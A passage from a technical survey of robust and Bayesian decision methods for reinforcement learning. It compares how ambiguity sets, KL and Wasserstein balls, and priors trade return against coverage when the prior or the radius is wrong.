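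Petrik and Russell compared guaranteed returns with true returns on a pest-control problem with 20 states and an informative prior. At 90% confidence, up to 10% of the guaranteed returns could have been higher than the true ones, but none were with any robust method they tested. Each method had therefore given up more return than its confidence level required.

More data reduce the price. When the posterior is normal, Lobo and colleagues bound the percentile return that the recursion gives up by

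$$\frac{2\,\Phi^{-1}(1-\delta/S)\,\sigma_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)\sqrt N},$$

where $N$ is the number of observations and $\sigma_{\max}$ is the largest standard deviation of a one-step return estimate, scaled to a single observation. For 50 states, $\delta=0.05$ and $\gamma=0.9$, this comes to $62\,\sigma_{\max}/\sqrt N$. An elliptical credible region at the same level is three times as wide, so it needs nine times as much data for the same bound.

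### Sets that need not contain the truth

The comparison of widths comes from Vishal Gupta's work on near-optimal Bayesian ambiguity sets, which Lobo and colleagues adapt to MDPs. These sets use the posterior to decide how far the worst case should reach in each direction. For a normal posterior with mean $\bar p$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the set is the ellipsoid

$$(p-\bar p)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(p-\bar p)\le z^2,\qquad z=\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha).$$

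The lowest value of $p^\top v$ in this set is $\bar p^\top v-z\sqrt{v^\top\Sigma v}$, which equals the posterior $\alpha$-quantile of $p^\top v$, so the bound is as tight as possible for each value function $v$ taken separately. At 95% confidence, the set contains only 39% of the posterior probability when there are five possible next states, and 2.5% when there are ten.

The smaller set gives up less return but leaves no margin for a wrong prior. Suppose the prior shifts the posterior mean of $p^\top v$ upward by one posterior standard deviation, and the posterior otherwise has the right width. The smaller set's bound then holds on 74% of data sets instead of 95%. A 95% credible ellipsoid for five next states extends 3.08 standard deviations in each direction instead of 1.645, so its bound still holds on 98%. If the shift is two standard deviations, the smaller set's bound holds on 36% of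 data sets and the ellipsoid's on 86%. The ellipsoid's extra size can thus protect against a wrong prior, though nobody chose it for that purpose and it seems wasteful when the prior is correct.

### A ball around every model in the posterior

A posterior over parameters does not help if no parameter describes the true system. Shapiro, Zhou and Lin (2021), in *Bayesian Distributionally Robust Optimization*, address this for one-off decisions. Let $f_\theta$ be the model's distribution of an uncertain quantity $\xi$, and let $G(x,\xi)$ be the cost of decision $x$. They solve

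$$\min_x\;\mathbb E_{\theta}\Big[\max_{Q:\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\|f_\theta)\le\varepsilon}\mathbb E_{\xi\sim Q}[G(x,\xi)]\,\Big|\,D\Big].$$

The method puts a Kullback–Leibler ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around each parameter's distribution $f_\theta$, finds the worst-case expected cost in each ball, and averages the results over the posterior. For small $\varepsilon$, each worst case is roughly $\mu_\theta+\sigma_\theta\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$, where $\mu_\theta$ and $\sigma_\theta$ are the mean and standard deviation of the cost under $f_\theta$.

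Under a wrong model, the objective converges to the worst case in the ball around the parameter closest to the truth. This limit is an upper bound on the true cost if the ball contains the true distribution. The prior does not affect the limit if its density is positive everywhere on a bounded parameter range. But with little data, the method offers no coverage, because it averages over parameters instead of taking a high quantile. With a radius of zero, it would give 0.045 in the running example.

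Shapiro and colleagues tested the method on a retailer who pays 8 for each unit of unmet demand and 3 for each unsold unit. True demand followed a normal distribution cut off at zero, but the model assumed an exponential one. They compared several rules for choosing the radius, testing each on 200 simulated data sets.

| Rule for the radius | Mean cost, 5 observations | Variance | Mean cost, 20 observations | Variance |
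|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero (posterior average) | 35.8 | 1,119 | 32.2 | 833 |
| Smallest ball holding a distribution with the same best decision | 36.2 | 824 | 33.2 | 601 |
| Ball meant to hold the true distribution | 43.1 | 802 | 38.6 | 479 |

Trying to cover the true distribution raised the mean cost by about 20%. Covering only what matters for the decision raised it by 1% to 3% and still reduced the variance by more than a quarter. The second rule has to estimate the best decision from the same few observations. When the exponential model was right and there were five observations, the mean cost rose by 0.7% under the second rule and 6% under the third. The reported results don't include how often the worst-case value was above the true cost, so they don't measure coverage.

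Shapiro and colleagues also compared the Bayesian method with one that uses no model, an order-2 Wasserstein ball around the recorded data. The Bayesian method had the better trade-off between mean and variance when the exponential model was right, and the Wasserstein ball did when the model was wrong.

To guard against a wrong prior, they suggest a variant that puts the ball around the posterior itself. In the running example, the posterior from the uniform prior is at a Kullback–Leibler divergence of

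$$\ln\frac{21}{119}+\frac{119}{21}-1=2.93$$

from the posterior based on the Beta(1,99) prior. A ball around the optimistic posterior therefore needs a radius of 2.93 to include the cautious one, and 20 clean trials do not show that so large a radius is necessary.

### One ball around the prediction

*Distributionally Robust Optimisation with Bayesian Ambiguity Sets* (Dellaporta, O'Hara and Damoulas, 2024) uses the posterior to define a single ambiguity set and takes one worst case over it. In one version, described in *Decision Making under the Exponential Family* (2024), the set is a Kullback–Leibler ball around the posterior predictive distribution, the average of the model's predictions over the posterior. For many standard families of distributions, the worst case has a closed-form dual, which avoids solving a separate problem for each posterior sample. On the retailer's problem, the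 paper reports a better trade-off between mean and variance than Bayesian distributionally robust optimization when there are few samples.

In the running example, the predictive failure probability is 1/22, or about 0.045, and a radius of 0.06 raises it to 0.133, the same as the posterior percentile. But very different amounts of data can produce the same prediction. With the uniform prior, 99 failures in 2,198 trials also give 1/22, so the same radius would give the same bound, even though the learner would then know the failure probability quite precisely. The designer therefore has to shrink the radius as data accumulate.

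Errors in the prior also carry over to the ball. With the Beta(1,99) prior, the predictive failure probability is 0.008, and a radius of 0.06 raises it only to 0.056. If the true value is 0.12, the action exceeds a budget of 0.10 but is still accepted. Rejecting it would take a radius above 0.16.

### Wrong priors against wrong radii

*Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Han, He and Liu, 2026) compares a Bayesian learner with robust ones when the dynamics change after training. In one game, the learner sees how many of ten coins landed heads and bets on whether the next toss of all ten will give more heads or fewer. During training, each coin lands heads with probability 0.6. The test measures the worst cost over a range of other probabilities.

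Applying CVaR to the posterior gave lower worst-case costs than using the posterior mean. When the change was small, the Bayesian learner did better than two robust learners, one with a Kullback–Leibler set and one with a Wasserstein set. The robust learners had an advantage only when the change roughly matched the radius of their sets. Under large changes, all the methods performed similarly.

The Bayesian learner's protection is temporary. Han and colleagues prove that its posterior converges to the true kernel of the training environment, at which point CVaR equals the mean and the learner has no protection against a change in the coins. The robust learners keep a margin against such a change, which is why they never reached the best policy for the training environment.

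Han and colleagues also applied their method to hedging two stock-index options with historical prices. The more cautious choice, CVaR over the posterior, led to losses of 401 and 190, compared with 96 and 99 when using the mean. Each result depends on a single year of prices.

They also varied the prior, but both priors were reasonable. One expressed ignorance, and the other was centred on a heads probability of 2/3, close to the true 0.6, and sped up learning. Like Shapiro and colleagues and Lobo and colleagues, they did not vary the error in the prior and the error in the radius side by side, and none of these experiments has a separate cost limit. Which error reduces performance more in constrained reinforcement learning, and by how much, therefore remains an open empirical question.

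The running example gives a partial answer for one action. Suppose its true failure probability is 0.12 and the budget is 0.10. After 20 trials without a failure, a mildly optimistic Beta(1,9) prior and a ball of radius 0.098 around the observed failure rate both give an upper bound of 0.098, so both methods allow the action. Both bounds fall below the true value only when none of the 20 trials fails, which happens in 7.8% of data sets.

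When the errors are larger, a wrong prior can reduce coverage far more than a radius that is too small. Coverage is 44% with a radius of zero and 0.02% with the Beta(1,99) prior. The prior can do more harm because it pulls the estimate itself away from the data, while a radius that is too small only adds too little margin to the estimate.

With more data the order reverses. Coverage with the Beta(1,99) prior slowly recovers, while with a radius of zero it stays near one half.
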